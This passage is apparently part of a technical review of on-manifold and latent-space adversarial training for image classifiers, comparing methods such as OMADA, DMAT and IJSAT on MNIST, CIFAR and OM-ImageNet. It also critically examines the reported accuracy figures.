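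Xiao and colleagues provide further evidence with attacks that don't use a generator. When they restricted ℓ2 pixel attacks to the 100 directions in which a class's images vary most, the classifier trained on those attacks reached 96.17% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. The size of the gain is uncertain because the clean accuracies they report for ordinary and pixel training, 92.14% and 95.71%, may be swapped. If so, the gain is half a point instead of four. They also chose 100 directions because that number gave the best test accuracy of the several they tried, which makes a lucky result more likely. On CIFAR-100, the same method only equalled ordinary training. Restricting the attacks to low-variance directions never beat ordinary training on CIFAR-10. Xiao and colleagues suggest that attacks along high-variance directions change the distribution of images only a little, so the benefit of extra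 variety outweighs the harm.

The effect of the radius is harder to judge, because values of η aren't comparable across generators and the table doesn't include two radii for any one generator. On OM-ImageNet, at the same radius, clean accuracy was 2.67 points lower after training with the five-step attack than with the one-step attack, a larger gap than chance would normally produce with 7,200 test images.

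That comparison also goes against the claim that robustness on the manifold is essentially generalization. Five-step training produced a classifier that resisted latent attacks better but was less accurate. Pixel training also slightly improved resistance to latent attacks while lowering clean accuracy. Stutz and colleagues found their link by changing the number of training images, so it need not hold when the training method changes. In the OM-ImageNet result, the stronger attack may have changed more labels, which would make its training images less useful, or it may have concentrated the classifier on images too rare to matter in the test set.

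### Ambiguous images and calibration

Latent attacks can also be used to find images whose class is ambiguous, and a classifier can then be trained to be appropriately uncertain about them. Patel, Beluch and colleagues (2019) developed a version called OMADA, described in *On-manifold Adversarial Data Augmentation Improves Uncertainty Calibration*. They aimed to improve calibration, the match between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy, because modern networks are often overconfident. If a well-calibrated classifier gives 1,000 images a confidence of 90%, it classifies about 900 of them correctly.

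OMADA uses BigBiGAN, a GAN that also trains an encoder, and works as follows:

1. Train the encoder and generator together with a second classifier that predicts the class from the latent code.
2. Start from the code of a training image, choose a different class, and use 1,000 PGD steps to move the code until the code classifier predicts that class.
3. Take codes from along this path and decode them into images. Those near the middle show features of several classes, like a digit between a 0 and a 1.
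4. Label each image with the code classifier's probabilities, for example 60% for one class and 40% for another. These are called soft labels.
5. Train the image classifier on batches that are half real images and half decoded ones.

Unlike latent training, this method attacks the code classifier, so its images don't target the weaknesses of the network being trained. It also has no radius, since the path may cross into another class, and it labels each image by its code, so an image that changes class still gets the right label as long as the code classifier is right.

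The table gives averages over five runs on CIFAR-10 for the DenseNet and Wide-ResNet architectures, with accuracy in per cent. To measure calibration error, where lower is better, Patel and colleagues sorted the test images by confidence, divided them into groups of equal size and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Training | DenseNet calibration error | DenseNet accuracy | Wide-ResNet calibration error | Wide-ResNet accuracy |
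|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0319 | 92.77 | 0.0341 | 91.60 |
| OMADA, soft labels | 0.0138 | 94.53 | 0.0208 | 95.77 |
| OMADA, most probable class as label | 0.0058 | 93.65 | 0.0172 | 95.15 |
| OMADA, equal probability for every class | 0.0260 | 93.89 | 0.0274 | 95.45 |
| OMADA, favouring the most ambiguous images | 0.0273 | 94.99 | 0.0207 | 96.02 |

OMADA raised accuracy by 1.8 points on DenseNet and 4.2 points on Wide-ResNet. Accuracy varied by less than 0.2 points between repeated runs, so these gains are unlikely to be due to chance. OMADA also cut the calibration error by more than half on DenseNet and by about 40% on Wide-ResNet. Replacing the soft labels with the most probable class improved calibration further but lowered accuracy somewhat.

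The version with equal probabilities raised accuracy by 1.1 points on DenseNet and 3.9 on Wide-ResNet, even though its labels for the generated images contain no information about their class. On Wide-ResNet, that is over 90% of the gain with soft labels, so most of the improvement there can't have come from learning the right answer for particular images near a class border. More probably, the extra images acted as a general regularizer and reduced overfitting. The networks in the table trained without random crops and flips, which usually help with this, so there was much room for improvement. OMADA still improved accuracy when Patel and colleagues added crops and flips. Their comparisons didn't include images decoded from random codes, so they don't show how much the attack path contributed.

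If only calibration matters, temperature scaling takes much less computation. After training, it divides all of a network's scores by one number, chosen on held-out images, which changes the network's confidence but not its answers. On CIFAR-10 it mostly gave a lower calibration error than OMADA, and combining the two gave the lowest. On CIFAR-100, OMADA alone was about as good or better, with an error up to three times smaller. Networks trained with the version of OMADA that favours ambiguous images were also much better at recognising images from another dataset by their low confidence. When Patel and colleagues mixed SVHN house numbers with CIFAR-10 pictures, a DenseNet trained this way gave a random CIFAR-10 picture higher confidence than a random house number 97% of the time, compared with 91% after ordinary training.

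## Searching for pairs of latent codes to strengthen pixel training

Every latent attack described so far starts from a training image. In *The Robust Manifold Defense*, Ilyas, Jalal and colleagues (2017) instead let the attacker search the whole latent space for two codes whose images are almost identical but which the classifier assigns to different classes. Neither image needs to be in the training set, and the search uses no labels.

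They designed the search to find weaknesses in projection defences such as Defense-GAN. A variant that looks for one misclassified image near a given digit cut Defense-GAN's accuracy on MNIST to 3%. In a 2019 revision of the paper, they also used the pairs to improve a classifier that had already had pixel training.

### How far apart the two images may be

Ilyas and colleagues use η for the distance, measured in pixels, between a real image and the nearest image the generator can make. Their projection defence rejects any image for which this distance is η or more. In a latent attack, η instead denotes the limit on changes to the code.

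Suppose an attacker makes two perturbed versions of an image x, called x₁ and x₂, each within ε of x. The defence accepts both and replaces them with the generated images G(z) and G(z′). By the triangle inequality, the direct distance between two points is never longer than a detour through other points, so

$$\|G(z)-G(z')\| \le \underbrace{\|G(z)-x_1\|}_{\le\,\eta} + \underbrace{\|x_1-x\|}_{\le\,\varepsilon} + \underbrace{\|x-x_2\|}_{\le\,\varepsilon} + \underbrace{\|x_2-G(z')\|}_{\le\,\eta} \le 2\eta+2\varepsilon$$

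If one of the two images is the unperturbed original, one ε drops out and the bound is 2η + ε.

If the defence gives x₁ and x₂ different classes, then the images of z and z′ lie within 2η + 2ε of each other, and the classifier gives them different classes. A classifier with no such pair therefore can't be attacked in this way. A classifier that has such a pair may still resist the attack, because the pair may lie far from any real image, or the inversion step may not return exactly these two codes. Ilyas and colleagues call the search an "overpowered" attack for this reason.

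The bound limits the change in the image, not the change in the code, so it doesn't matter how strongly the generator stretches different directions of its latent space. But if the generator is poor, η is large, and the two images may differ visibly and may have different correct labels.

### The objective and the search

The training objective combines the worst pair with the ordinary loss on real images:

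$$\min_\theta\; \mu \max_{\|G(z)-G(z')\|_2 \le 2\eta+2\varepsilon} \|f_\theta(G(z)) - f_\theta(G(z'))\|_2^2 \;+\; (1-\mu)\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i)$$

f gives the probability of each class, and the weight μ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the pairs count. The second term is necessary because a classifier that gives every image the same answer would make the first term zero.

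The first term only requires the classifier to give similar answers for the two images, which avoids part of the labelling problem in latent training. It uses no labels, so a pair near the border between 5 and 6 can't be mislabelled, and the classifier can satisfy the term by being equally unsure about both images.

To find a pair, the attacker adds a penalty for exceeding the distance limit and adjusts its weight λ during the search:

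$$\max_{z,z'} \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \|f_\theta(G(z)) - f_\theta(G(z'))\|_2^2 - \lambda\left(\|G(z)-G(z')\|_2^2 - (2\eta+2\varepsilon)^2\right)$$

Gradient steps on the two latent codes push the answers apart. λ grows when the distance between the images exceeds the limit, pulling them back together, and shrinks otherwise. Unlike the projection step in PGD, this doesn't guarantee that the final pair meets the limit.

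### What they did on MNIST

The procedure on MNIST differs from the objective above, since it alternates between pairs and pixel training:

1. Train a classifier on pixel attacks with an ℓ2 radius of 1.5, using 40 PGD steps of size 0.075, for 200 epochs (passes through the training images).
2. Search for 50 pairs, using 500 updates and a VAE as the generator.
3. Take one gradient step on the classifier's weights to bring its two answers for each pair closer together, with the loss multiplied by 0.01.
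4. Run pixel training for five more epochs.
5. Return to the second step, and repeat the loop about ten times.

The loss in the third step is the cross-entropy between the two answers, not their squared difference. Two identical 50:50 answers still have a cross-entropy of 0.69, so minimizing this loss favors confident answers as well as matching ones.

Ten rounds use only about 500 pairs, while the 50 epochs of pixel training between them use 2.75 million attacked images. Ilyas and colleagues warn against using many more pairs, because the classifier can then fit the generator's artefacts and end up guessing at random on real digits. They tried three, five and eight epochs of pixel training between batches of pairs, and five worked best on held-out images.

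Ilyas and colleagues hypothesize that the pairs help the classifier escape a poor solution. With long enough pixel training, the network resists the attack on every training image, but its robust accuracy on test images levels off at about 90% after 10 to 20 epochs. The pairs contain images outside the training set, and a training step on them may move the weights to a point from which pixel training reaches a better solution. The paper does not report a run with the same schedule but without the pairs, so the extra epochs or the repeated restarting of pixel training could account for some of the gain.

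### Robust accuracy, and whether to believe it

The table gives accuracy in per cent on the MNIST test images. All three classifiers trained on attacks with an ℓ2 radius of 1.5.

| Attack | Pixel training | TRADES | Pixel training with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-40, radius 1.5 | 89.93 | 91.88 | 96.26 |
| PGD-100, radius 1.5 | 89.87 | 91.82 | 96.25 |
| PGD-40, radius 2.5 | 76.09 | 69.59 | 95.21 |
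| PGD-100, radius 2.5 | 75.90 | 68.86 | 95.16 |

These figures don't match the gains Ilyas and colleagues state in the text. They report an 8% improvement over the initial pixel-trained model, but in the table the gain is 6.3 points at radius 1.5. They also claim at least 5% over the previous best method, but the gain over TRADES in the table is 4.4 points. At radius 2.5 the gain over pixel training is 19 points, far more than either claim.

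The result at radius 2.5 is suspicious. When the radius increases from 1.5 to 2.5, accuracy falls by about 14 points with pixel training and 22 with TRADES, but by only one point for the classifier trained with pairs. If that one-point drop were accurate, only about one test digit in a hundred would have its nearest misclassified image at a distance between 1.5 and 2.5, even though the classifier never trained on perturbations larger than 1.5.

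Other robust MNIST networks behave very differently. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann et al., 2018) trained one on perturbations of up to 2.4, then ran three attacks on it and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each digit. Accuracy was 87.2% at radius 1.5 and 74.8% at radius 2. Half of the digits had a misclassified image within about 2.55, so accuracy at 2.5 must have been only a little over 50%. Some of the attacked digits had really changed class, including a 0 that had become a 6, and a classifier should not keep the original label for those. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) tested another network trained on ℓ2 attacks. Its accuracy fell from 83.4% at radius 1.5 to 37.6% at radius 2.5 under PGD with 100 restarts.

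PGD has overestimated ℓ2 robustness on MNIST before, and by a wide margin. The ℓ2 resistance that Mądry and colleagues saw in their ℓ∞-trained network extended, by their account, even to radius 4.5. Other researchers later attacked the published network with stronger methods:

| Attack on the ℓ∞-trained MNIST network | Accuracy at radius 1.5 | Accuracy at radius 2 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, one start (Croce and Hein) | 86.0 | 77.8 |
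| PGD, 100 starts (Croce and Hein) | 77.0 | 57.8 |
| Three attacks combined (Rony and colleagues) | 67.3 | 38.6 |
| FAB, 100 starts (Croce and Hein) | 12.2 | 0.2 |

The last attack, FAB, is Croce and Hein's own. It looks for the nearest misclassified image instead of the highest loss within a fixed ball. To do this, it treats the decision boundary near the current image as flat, moves to the closest point on it and keeps steering back towards the original image. It found misclassified images at an average distance of 1.12, so the distance of about 5.0 that Gilmer and colleagues gave for Mądry's network is probably far too large. This weakens their comparison between that network and an ordinary one.

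PGD fails here because of gradient masking, where misclassified images exist nearby but the gradient doesn't lead towards them. One cause is overconfidence. A network can give the correct class a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient of the loss to zero. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a CIFAR-10 network with 90.2% accuracy under PGD. Dividing all its output scores by a million, which doesn't change any of its answers, cut this to 12.9%, and a larger step size cut it to 2.5%. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, also found large overestimates of ℓ2 robustness with a method that doesn't follow the gradient of the loss. Many networks are exactly linear within small regions of the input space, so the method solves for the nearest misclassified image in one region after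 another.

The 100-step rows in the first table don't remove this doubt. For the classifier trained with pairs, accuracy is at most 0.05 points lower with 100 steps than with 40, so 40 steps were enough for this search, but a search without a useful gradient wouldn't get any further with more steps either. Ilyas and colleagues report no attack other than PGD on this classifier, and they don't give the step size for testing.

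None of this proves that their classifier masks its gradients. They trained it on ℓ2 attacks, and the worst overestimates above come from networks trained on ℓ∞ attacks. On Croce and Hein's ℓ2-trained network, PGD was about as strong as FAB. Still, 95% at radius 2.5 is so far above what similar networks achieve that the attack probably missed many misclassified images. The gain at 1.5 is more believable but was measured with the same attack. Ilyas and colleagues released the trained weights, so running FAB on them would test these results directly.

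### Pairs of faces

Ilyas and colleagues also trained a classifier to label CelebA faces as male or female, this time without any pixel training. Each training step combined the ordinary loss on photographs with the disagreement on a new batch of pairs. The generator was BEGAN, a type of GAN. They limited the distance between the two images in each pair to about 1.57, or an average change of roughly two brightness levels out of 255 in each colour value.

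Against an ordinarily trained classifier, the search ran for 10,000 steps, and 93% of its pairs were close enough to count under a check that allowed 2.5 times the intended squared distance. The classifier gave the two images different answers in 57% of those pairs. The images often differed in small but meaningful ways, such as a trace of facial hair or wider eyes, and many of the faces were ambiguous even to people.

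After training with pairs, a new search of the same length found pairs with different answers only 22% of the time. The average KL divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is 0 when they are equal, fell from 2.47 to 0.08. A divergence of 2.47 is about the difference between probabilities of 94:6 and 6:94, while 0.08 is about that between 60:40 and 40:60. Accuracy on unperturbed photographs stayed at 97%.

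The divergence is the better measure of success, because we can't expect the share of pairs with different answers to reach zero. If the codes change gradually from those of a male face to those of a female face, the classifier has to switch its answer somewhere along the way. The two images on either side of the switch are a valid pair, and training can only make the switch less abrupt.

This experiment doesn't show whether the classifier became more robust to pixel attacks on real photographs. Ilyas and colleagues ran such attacks only with the projection step in front of the classifier:

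| Test on CelebA | Ordinary classifier | Ordinary classifier with projection | Pair-trained classifier with projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed photographs | 97% | 84% | 90% |
| PGD, ε = 0.05 | 0% | 70% | 84% |
| PGD, ε = 0.1 | 0% | 62% | 75% |

Projection provides most of the protection, since it raises the ordinary classifier's accuracy from 0% to 70% before any training on pairs. Training on pairs adds another 14 points at ε = 0.05, though part of this is the 6-point gain on unperturbed photographs. These figures may be too high, because the latent search that broke Defense-GAN targeted the same projection step.

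Ilyas and colleagues report inconsistent results for the pair search itself. They say the ordinary classifier with projection had 0% accuracy against this search, but also that none of the pairs changed the classifier's answer.

### Why latent training can still fail on its own

The MNIST gain is consistent with the finding that latent training gives almost no protection against pixel attacks, because the pairs were only used alongside pixel training. The classifier already had 89.93% robust accuracy from pixel training before it was trained on any pairs, and it went through five more epochs of pixel training after every batch of pairs.

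Training on pairs alone would leave the same weaknesses as training on other latent attacks. In the earlier example with two-pixel images, both images of any pair have x₂ = 0, so training on pairs would not change the weight of 10 on x₂.

Pairs could still help robustness carry over to new images, since a network can resist attacks on all its training images and fail on one test image in ten. Stutz and colleagues found that latent training helped most when training images were scarce, so generated images could plausibly also help pixel robustness carry over to new digits. But their classifiers trained on latent attacks in every batch, and 500 pairs are very few to have a similar effect among 55,000 training digits.

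## Training on latent and pixel attacks together

Latent training and pixel training each leave open the weakness that the other closes, so one can train on both kinds of attack at once. Lin and colleagues did this with DMAT, which adds the two losses:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \Big\{ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(f_\theta(g(w_i)+\delta),\, y_i) \;+\; \max_{\|\lambda\|_\infty \le \eta} L(f_\theta(g(w_i+\lambda)),\, y_i) \Big\}$$

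The pixel and latent attacks are searched for separately. The pixel attack changes the generated image g(wᵢ) directly and keeps its latent code wᵢ fixed, while the latent attack changes the code and adds no separate pixel perturbation. The classifier then trains on both resulting images with the original label.

A stricter objective would count only the larger of the two losses for each image. Both losses are positive, so their sum is between one and two times the larger one. Lowering the sum therefore also limits the larger loss.

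### A training step and its cost

For each batch, DMAT works as follows:

1. Load the stored codes, the images the generator makes from them, and the labels.
2. Run five PGD steps on the pixels, with ε = 4/255.
3. Run five PGD steps on the codes, with η = 0.02, passing every gradient back through StyleGAN.
4. Compute the classifier's loss on both attacked images, add the two and update the weights once.

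The other settings are the same as for the classifiers trained on one kind of attack: a ResNet-50, at most 20 passes through the data, and a learning rate that rises and falls in a cycle.

Five-step pixel training needs six forward and backward passes through the classifier per image, five for the attack and one for the update. DMAT needs twelve, plus passes through StyleGAN for its latent attack. If a generator pass takes as much compute as a classifier pass, DMAT needs almost three times the compute of pixel training.

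### Results on OM-ImageNet

The table sets DMAT's test accuracy, in per cent, beside that of the classifiers trained on one kind of attack or none.

| Training | Clean | PGD-50 | Worst of three pixel attacks | OM-PGD-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.72 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| Pixel, five steps | 73.31 | 38.88 | 38.80 | 7.23 |
| Latent, five steps | 78.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 27.53 |
| DMAT | 77.96 | 37.86 | 36.66 | 20.53 |

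DMAT kept nearly all of the clean accuracy of latent training and most of the PGD-50 accuracy of pixel training. Compared with pixel training, its clean accuracy was 4.65 points higher, and it correctly classified almost three times as many images under the latent attack. Its accuracy under PGD-50 was one point lower (about 73 of the 7,200 test images), a difference small enough that a second training run might reverse it. Against the latent attack, DMAT was seven points less accurate than latent training.

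The worst-of-three results are less favourable to DMAT. Testing with three attacks instead of PGD-50 alone lowered the pixel-trained classifier's score by 0.08 points and DMAT's by 1.2 points, so PGD-50 missed more of DMAT's weaknesses. A stronger set of attacks might widen this difference.

### Attacks that were absent from training

Lin and colleagues also tested the classifiers on seven attacks that none of them had trained on, taken from a test suite that Daniel Kang and colleagues published in 2019. The fog and snow attacks search for the artificial weather that raises the loss most. The elastic attack shifts small patches of the image, the Gabor attack adds wavy noise, and the JPEG attack changes the numbers that the JPEG format uses to store the image. The other two are pixel attacks with different limits, one an ℓ2 ball and the other an ℓ1 ball, which limits the sum of the absolute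 changes. Accuracy is in per cent.

| Attack | Ordinary | Pixel | Latent, five steps | DMAT | DMAT minus pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.03 | 19.76 | 22.39 | 31.78 | +12.02 |
| Snow | 0.06 | 46.39 | 28.38 | 51.19 | +4.80 |
| Elastic | 1.20 | 50.32 | 48.74 | 56.09 | +5.77 |
| Gabor | 0.03 | 50.43 | 5.19 | 51.61 | +1.18 |
| JPEG | 0.00 | 10.23 | 0.49 | 14.31 | +4.08 |
| ℓ2 | 1.70 | 41.98 | 5.92 | 51.36 | +9.38 |
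| ℓ1 | 0.00 | 21.21 | 14.67 | 29.68 | +8.47 |

DMAT, which trains on both attacks, scored higher than latent training or pixel training alone in every row, and beat pixel training by 6.5 points on average. Latent training alone beat pixel training only on fog.

Part of the gain comes from DMAT's higher clean accuracy, because an attack can only fool a classifier on images it would otherwise get right. Under the Gabor attack, the pixel-trained classifier kept 69% of its clean accuracy and DMAT kept 66%, so DMAT was no more resistant to that attack. On snow, higher clean accuracy alone would account for about three of the 4.8 points gained. The gains on fog and ℓ2 are too large to come from clean accuracy alone. DMAT kept 41% of its clean accuracy under fog, against 27% for pixel training, and 66% under ℓ2, against 57%.

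The ℓ1 row may be unreliable. Lin and colleagues repeated these tests on the original photographs, and each adversarially trained classifier has the same ℓ1 figure in both sets of tests, to two decimal places. No other attack shows this, so one set of ℓ1 figures was probably copied from the other.

### The TRADES version

TRADES, the method that separates the clean error from the boundary error, extends to two attacks in the same way:

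$$\min_\theta \sum_i L(f_\theta(x_i), y_i) + \beta \max_{\delta} L(f_\theta(x_i), f_\theta(x_i+\delta)) + \beta \max_{\lambda} L(f_\theta(x_i), f_\theta(G(z_i+\lambda)))$$

Here xᵢ = G(zᵢ). The first two terms are ordinary TRADES, and the third applies the same penalty to the latent-attacked image. β sets the weight of both penalties, and Lin and colleagues used β = 6 for TRADES with pixel attacks. The third term doesn't use the label directly, but it still relies on the latent attack preserving the label, because it penalizes any change in output, even when the image generated from the new code belongs to a different class.

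A year later, Lau, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained their own TRADES classifier on OM-ImageNet in *Interpolated Joint Space Adversarial Training for Robust and Generalizable Defenses*, also using a ResNet-50, 20 epochs and β = 6. The table shows results for both TRADES runs and for DMAT with TRADES, in per cent.

| Test | TRADES, run by Lin and colleagues | TRADES, run by Lau and colleagues | DMAT with TRADES |
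|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 69.88 | 72.34 | 73.17 |
| PGD-50 | 46.06 | 47.76 | 42.57 |
| OM-PGD-50 | 8.92 | 10.04 | 26.82 |
| Fog | 18.14 | 26.86 | 30.64 |
| Snow | 47.63 | 51.13 | 46.62 |
| Elastic | 53.32 | 55.57 | 56.38 |
| Gabor | 54.33 | 55.79 | 53.43 |
| JPEG | 14.06 | 10.28 | 23.62 |
| ℓ2 | 46.36 | 46.75 | 55.09 |

The latent term has a larger downside with TRADES, where it lowered accuracy under PGD-50 from 46.06% to 42.57% and accuracy under snow and Gabor by about a point each. It also raised clean accuracy by 3.3 points and tripled accuracy under the latent attack. Compared with ordinary pixel training, the combined method was more accurate under every attack in the table and almost as accurate on clean images (73.17% against 73.31%).

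The two TRADES runs differ by 8.7 points on fog, although they use the same architecture, training length and β. DMAT with TRADES gains 12.5 points on fog over the first run but only 3.8 over the second, and its loss on snow grows from one point to 4.5. Its gains on JPEG, ℓ2 and the latent attack hold against both runs. The tables give one figure per classifier with no spread over repeated runs, so a difference of a few points on a single unseen attack is weak evidence.

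### Perturbing one image in both spaces

DMAT never applies its pixel and latent attacks to the same image, so a classifier can resist each attack alone and still fail against both together. In the two-pixel example, class 1 lies at (1, 0), a pixel attack may change each value by up to 0.1, and a latent attack may change x₁ by up to 0.5. Suppose the classifier's score is x₁ + 6x₂. A pixel attack can lower the score to 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and a latent attack can lower it to 0.5, so both fail. Combining the two attacks moves the point to (0.4, −0.1), where the score is −0.2 and the classifier is wrong.

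Lau and colleagues train against this attacker. Their joint space attack looks for one image with both kinds of perturbation:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon,\ \|\lambda\|_\infty \le \eta} L\big(f_\theta(G(G^{-1}(x)+\lambda)+\delta),\, y\big)$$

The generator's inverse, G⁻¹, gives the exact latent code of any image. A GAN has no such inverse, so the generator is Glow, a normalizing flow. A normalizing flow consists only of reversible steps, so running it backwards turns an image into its code in one pass.

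The attack starts from the latent code of x and updates δ and λ together, moving each by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss. One backward pass gives both gradients, so the attack needs half as many passes through the classifier as DMAT's two searches. As printed, the update rule replaces the old perturbation at each step instead of adding to it. This is presumably a mistake, since it would prevent any perturbation from growing beyond a single step.

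For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Lau and colleagues used a ResNet-18 and ten attack steps, with a pixel limit of ε = 8/255 and a latent limit of η = 0.02, though one passage gives the latent limit as 0.002. For OM-ImageNet, they used the same limits and five attack steps as Lin and colleagues.

Lau and colleagues attribute the benefit of the flow to what they call the exact manifold assumption, which requires every image x to have a code z with G(z) = x. The assumption is weaker than its name suggests. Glow's codes have as many values as the images, 3,072 for CIFAR-10, so every image has a code, including pure static. Even a generator that returns its input unchanged would satisfy the definition, and its latent attacks would be ordinary pixel attacks. Calling the attacked images "on-manifold" is therefore misleading, because every possible image is on the manifold. The flow does provide exact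 inversion and a different measure of distance between images. They prove that, without the pixel perturbation, their attack covers exactly the images whose codes lie within η of the original's code.

### Mixing two images before the attack

Their full method, Interpolated Joint Space Adversarial Training (IJSAT), adds mixup, a technique that blends two training images and their labels. For two images and a random share α between 0 and 1, it minimises

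$$\max_{\delta,\lambda}\; \alpha L(f_\theta(\hat{x}), y_i) + (1-\alpha) L(f_\theta(\hat{x}), y_j), \quad \hat{x} = G\big(G^{-1}(\alpha x_i + (1-\alpha)x_j)+\lambda\big)+\delta$$

Each training step blends two images, uses the flow to find the blend's latent code, attacks the code and the pixels together, and updates the classifier on the result. Blending can come first because the flow finds the code for a new blend in one pass. With a GAN, every blend would need its own search for a code.

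An earlier method, interpolated adversarial training (IAT), attacks two images separately and then blends them. Lau and colleagues argue that the blended perturbation αδᵢ + (1 − α)δⱼ is not the worst one for the blended image. With α = 0.7, a pixel that the first attack brightens by ε and the second darkens by ε ends up only 0.4ε brighter.

Most blends contain little of the second image. The share α is drawn from a beta distribution with both parameters set to 0.1, so about three quarters of the draws fall below 0.05 or above 0.95. This may be why the mixing step made little difference in the experiments.

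### What joint training achieved

Lau and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, OM-ImageNet and CIFAR-10-C, a corrupted version of CIFAR-10. They used AutoAttack as well as PGD on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The table gives accuracy in per cent. MART is a form of pixel training that treats images the classifier already misclassifies differently from other images.

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 PGD-20 | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 PGD-20 | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack |
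|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | 84.15 | 49.85 | 44.71 | 57.72 | 25.62 | 22.08 |
| DMAT, with a GAN | 82.77 | 45.01 | 34.08 | 59.99 | 22.49 | 19.34 |
| IAT | 86.45 | 47.88 | 41.27 | 61.86 | 23.55 | 19.69 |
| TRADES | 82.86 | 53.88 | 48.87 | 56.46 | 28.45 | 23.30 |
| MART | 82.81 | 53.25 | 45.58 | 52.81 | 29.49 | 24.09 |
| IJSAT | 83.16 | 53.68 | 47.58 | 55.83 | 29.84 | 23.97 |

Under AutoAttack, IJSAT was more accurate than pixel training by 2.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.9 on CIFAR-100, with slightly lower clean accuracy. But TRADES, which uses no generator, did better than IJSAT on CIFAR-10, and MART did marginally better on CIFAR-100. Lau and colleagues also added their joint latent and pixel attack to pixel training, MART and TRADES. On CIFAR-10, this raised AutoAttack accuracy less for methods that were already more robust: by 2.76 points for pixel training (to 47.47%), 0.95 for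 MART (to 46.53%) and 0.23 for TRADES (to 49.10%).

DMAT did worst under AutoAttack on both data sets. For CIFAR-10, its generator was a small GAN whose copies of the photographs differ visibly from the originals, and the test used the originals. With Glow in place of the GAN, DMAT reached 86.49% clean accuracy and 43.37% under AutoAttack, compared with 84.15% and 44.71% for pixel training. As on OM-ImageNet, DMAT was more accurate than pixel training on clean images but slightly less accurate under pixel attacks.

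Further CIFAR-10 runs show which part of the method matters:

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Elastic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel, ε = 8/255 | 84.15 | 44.71 | 45.16 |
| Pixel, ε = 16/255 | 68.91 | 47.32 | 47.09 |
| Pixel, ε = 32/255 | 37.11 | 28.91 | 21.67 |
| Joint attack with a GAN | 76.43 | 43.10 | 39.35 |
| Joint attack with Glow | 82.75 | 47.47 | 59.67 |
| Joint attack with Glow, mixing after the attack | 83.08 | 47.59 | 59.65 |
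| IJSAT (mixing before the attack) | 83.16 | 47.58 | 59.74 |

The joint attack can change an image by more than the pixel limit ε allows, so its benefit might come from the larger changes. Pixel training with ε doubled from 8/255 to 16/255 reached almost the same AutoAttack accuracy as joint training, but its clean accuracy fell by 15 points, compared with 1.4 for joint training. Lau and colleagues did not test a limit between these two values, which would have been the fairest comparison.

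Replacing Glow with a GAN made the joint attack worse than plain pixel training in all three columns, which confirms how harmful an inexact copy can be. The mixing step changed AutoAttack accuracy by about a tenth of a point. Lau and colleagues say its main benefit is that robust accuracy no longer declines after the learning rate drops at epoch 75.

On OM-ImageNet, IJSAT scored 73.72% on clean images, 50.85% under PGD-50 and 23.92% under the latent attack. It beat DMAT on every attack tested, including snow (57.23% against 51.19%) and JPEG (22.47% against 14.31%), but its clean accuracy was 4.2 points lower than DMAT's. The IJSAT paper reports no AutoAttack figure for this data set. It is also unclear about which generator produced the attacks. It states both that Glow was used for every model trained and that OM-ImageNet's stored codes made the flow unnecessary, but stored codes exist only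 for the original images, not for blends.

Without any pixel perturbation, IJSAT raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.2% to 96.9%, compared with 95.9% for mixup alone and 96.6% for an earlier method that used latent attacks on Glow without mixup. When trained with pixel perturbations of at most 1/255, IJSAT classified 84.6% of CIFAR-10-C images correctly, compared with 74.3% for ordinary training and 82.7% for training on pixel attacks. The classifier with 96.9% clean accuracy was not trained on pixel attacks and is separate from the one that reaches 47.58% under AutoAttack, which has a clean accuracy of 83.16%.

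### Weighted mixtures

Both DMAT and the joint attack fix how much each kind of attack counts. A more general objective gives the latent loss a weight ω between 0 and 1 and the pixel loss the rest:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i (1-\omega)\max_{\delta} L(f_\theta(x_i+\delta), y_i) + \omega \max_{\lambda} L(f_\theta(G(z_i+\lambda)), y_i)$$

Setting ω = 0 gives pixel training, ω = 1 gives latent training, and ω = 0.5 gives DMAT's objective up to a constant factor. Weighting the two losses equally may not give the two attacks equal influence on training, because images with a higher loss usually change the classifier's parameters more, and DMAT's classifier still misclassified far more latent-attacked images than pixel-attacked ones.

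Stutz and colleagues had already combined the two kinds of training in 2018 to control the trade-off between accuracy and pixel robustness. They published the result as a curve averaged over three networks. Adding latent training improved accuracy on new images but lowered robustness to pixel attacks. They saw the combination as a way to choose a point on that curve, not to maximize both.

The trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness varied between experiments. On OM-ImageNet, DMAT gained 4.65 percentage points of accuracy on clean images and lost one point under PGD-50, but with TRADES the gain and the loss were about equal. Xiao and colleagues, using conditional VAEs, added both kinds of attacked images to the training set, with the same limits as in their single-attack experiments, and found no gain in clean accuracy.

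| Data set and training | Clean | FGSM | PGD | One-step latent attack | Latent attack (PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, pixel | 98.73 | 96.50 | 95.51 | 52.17 | 15.53 |
| MNIST, latent | 98.63 | 20.63 | 2.11 | 99.66 | 96.78 |
| MNIST, joint | 98.45 | 97.31 | 95.70 | 99.27 | 96.03 |
| CIFAR-10, pixel | 80.72 | 56.42 | 50.18 | 14.27 | 8.51 |
| CIFAR-10, latent | 78.93 | 10.64 | 3.21 | 40.18 | 26.66 |
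| CIFAR-10, joint | 79.21 | 50.19 | 49.77 | 42.87 | 28.54 |

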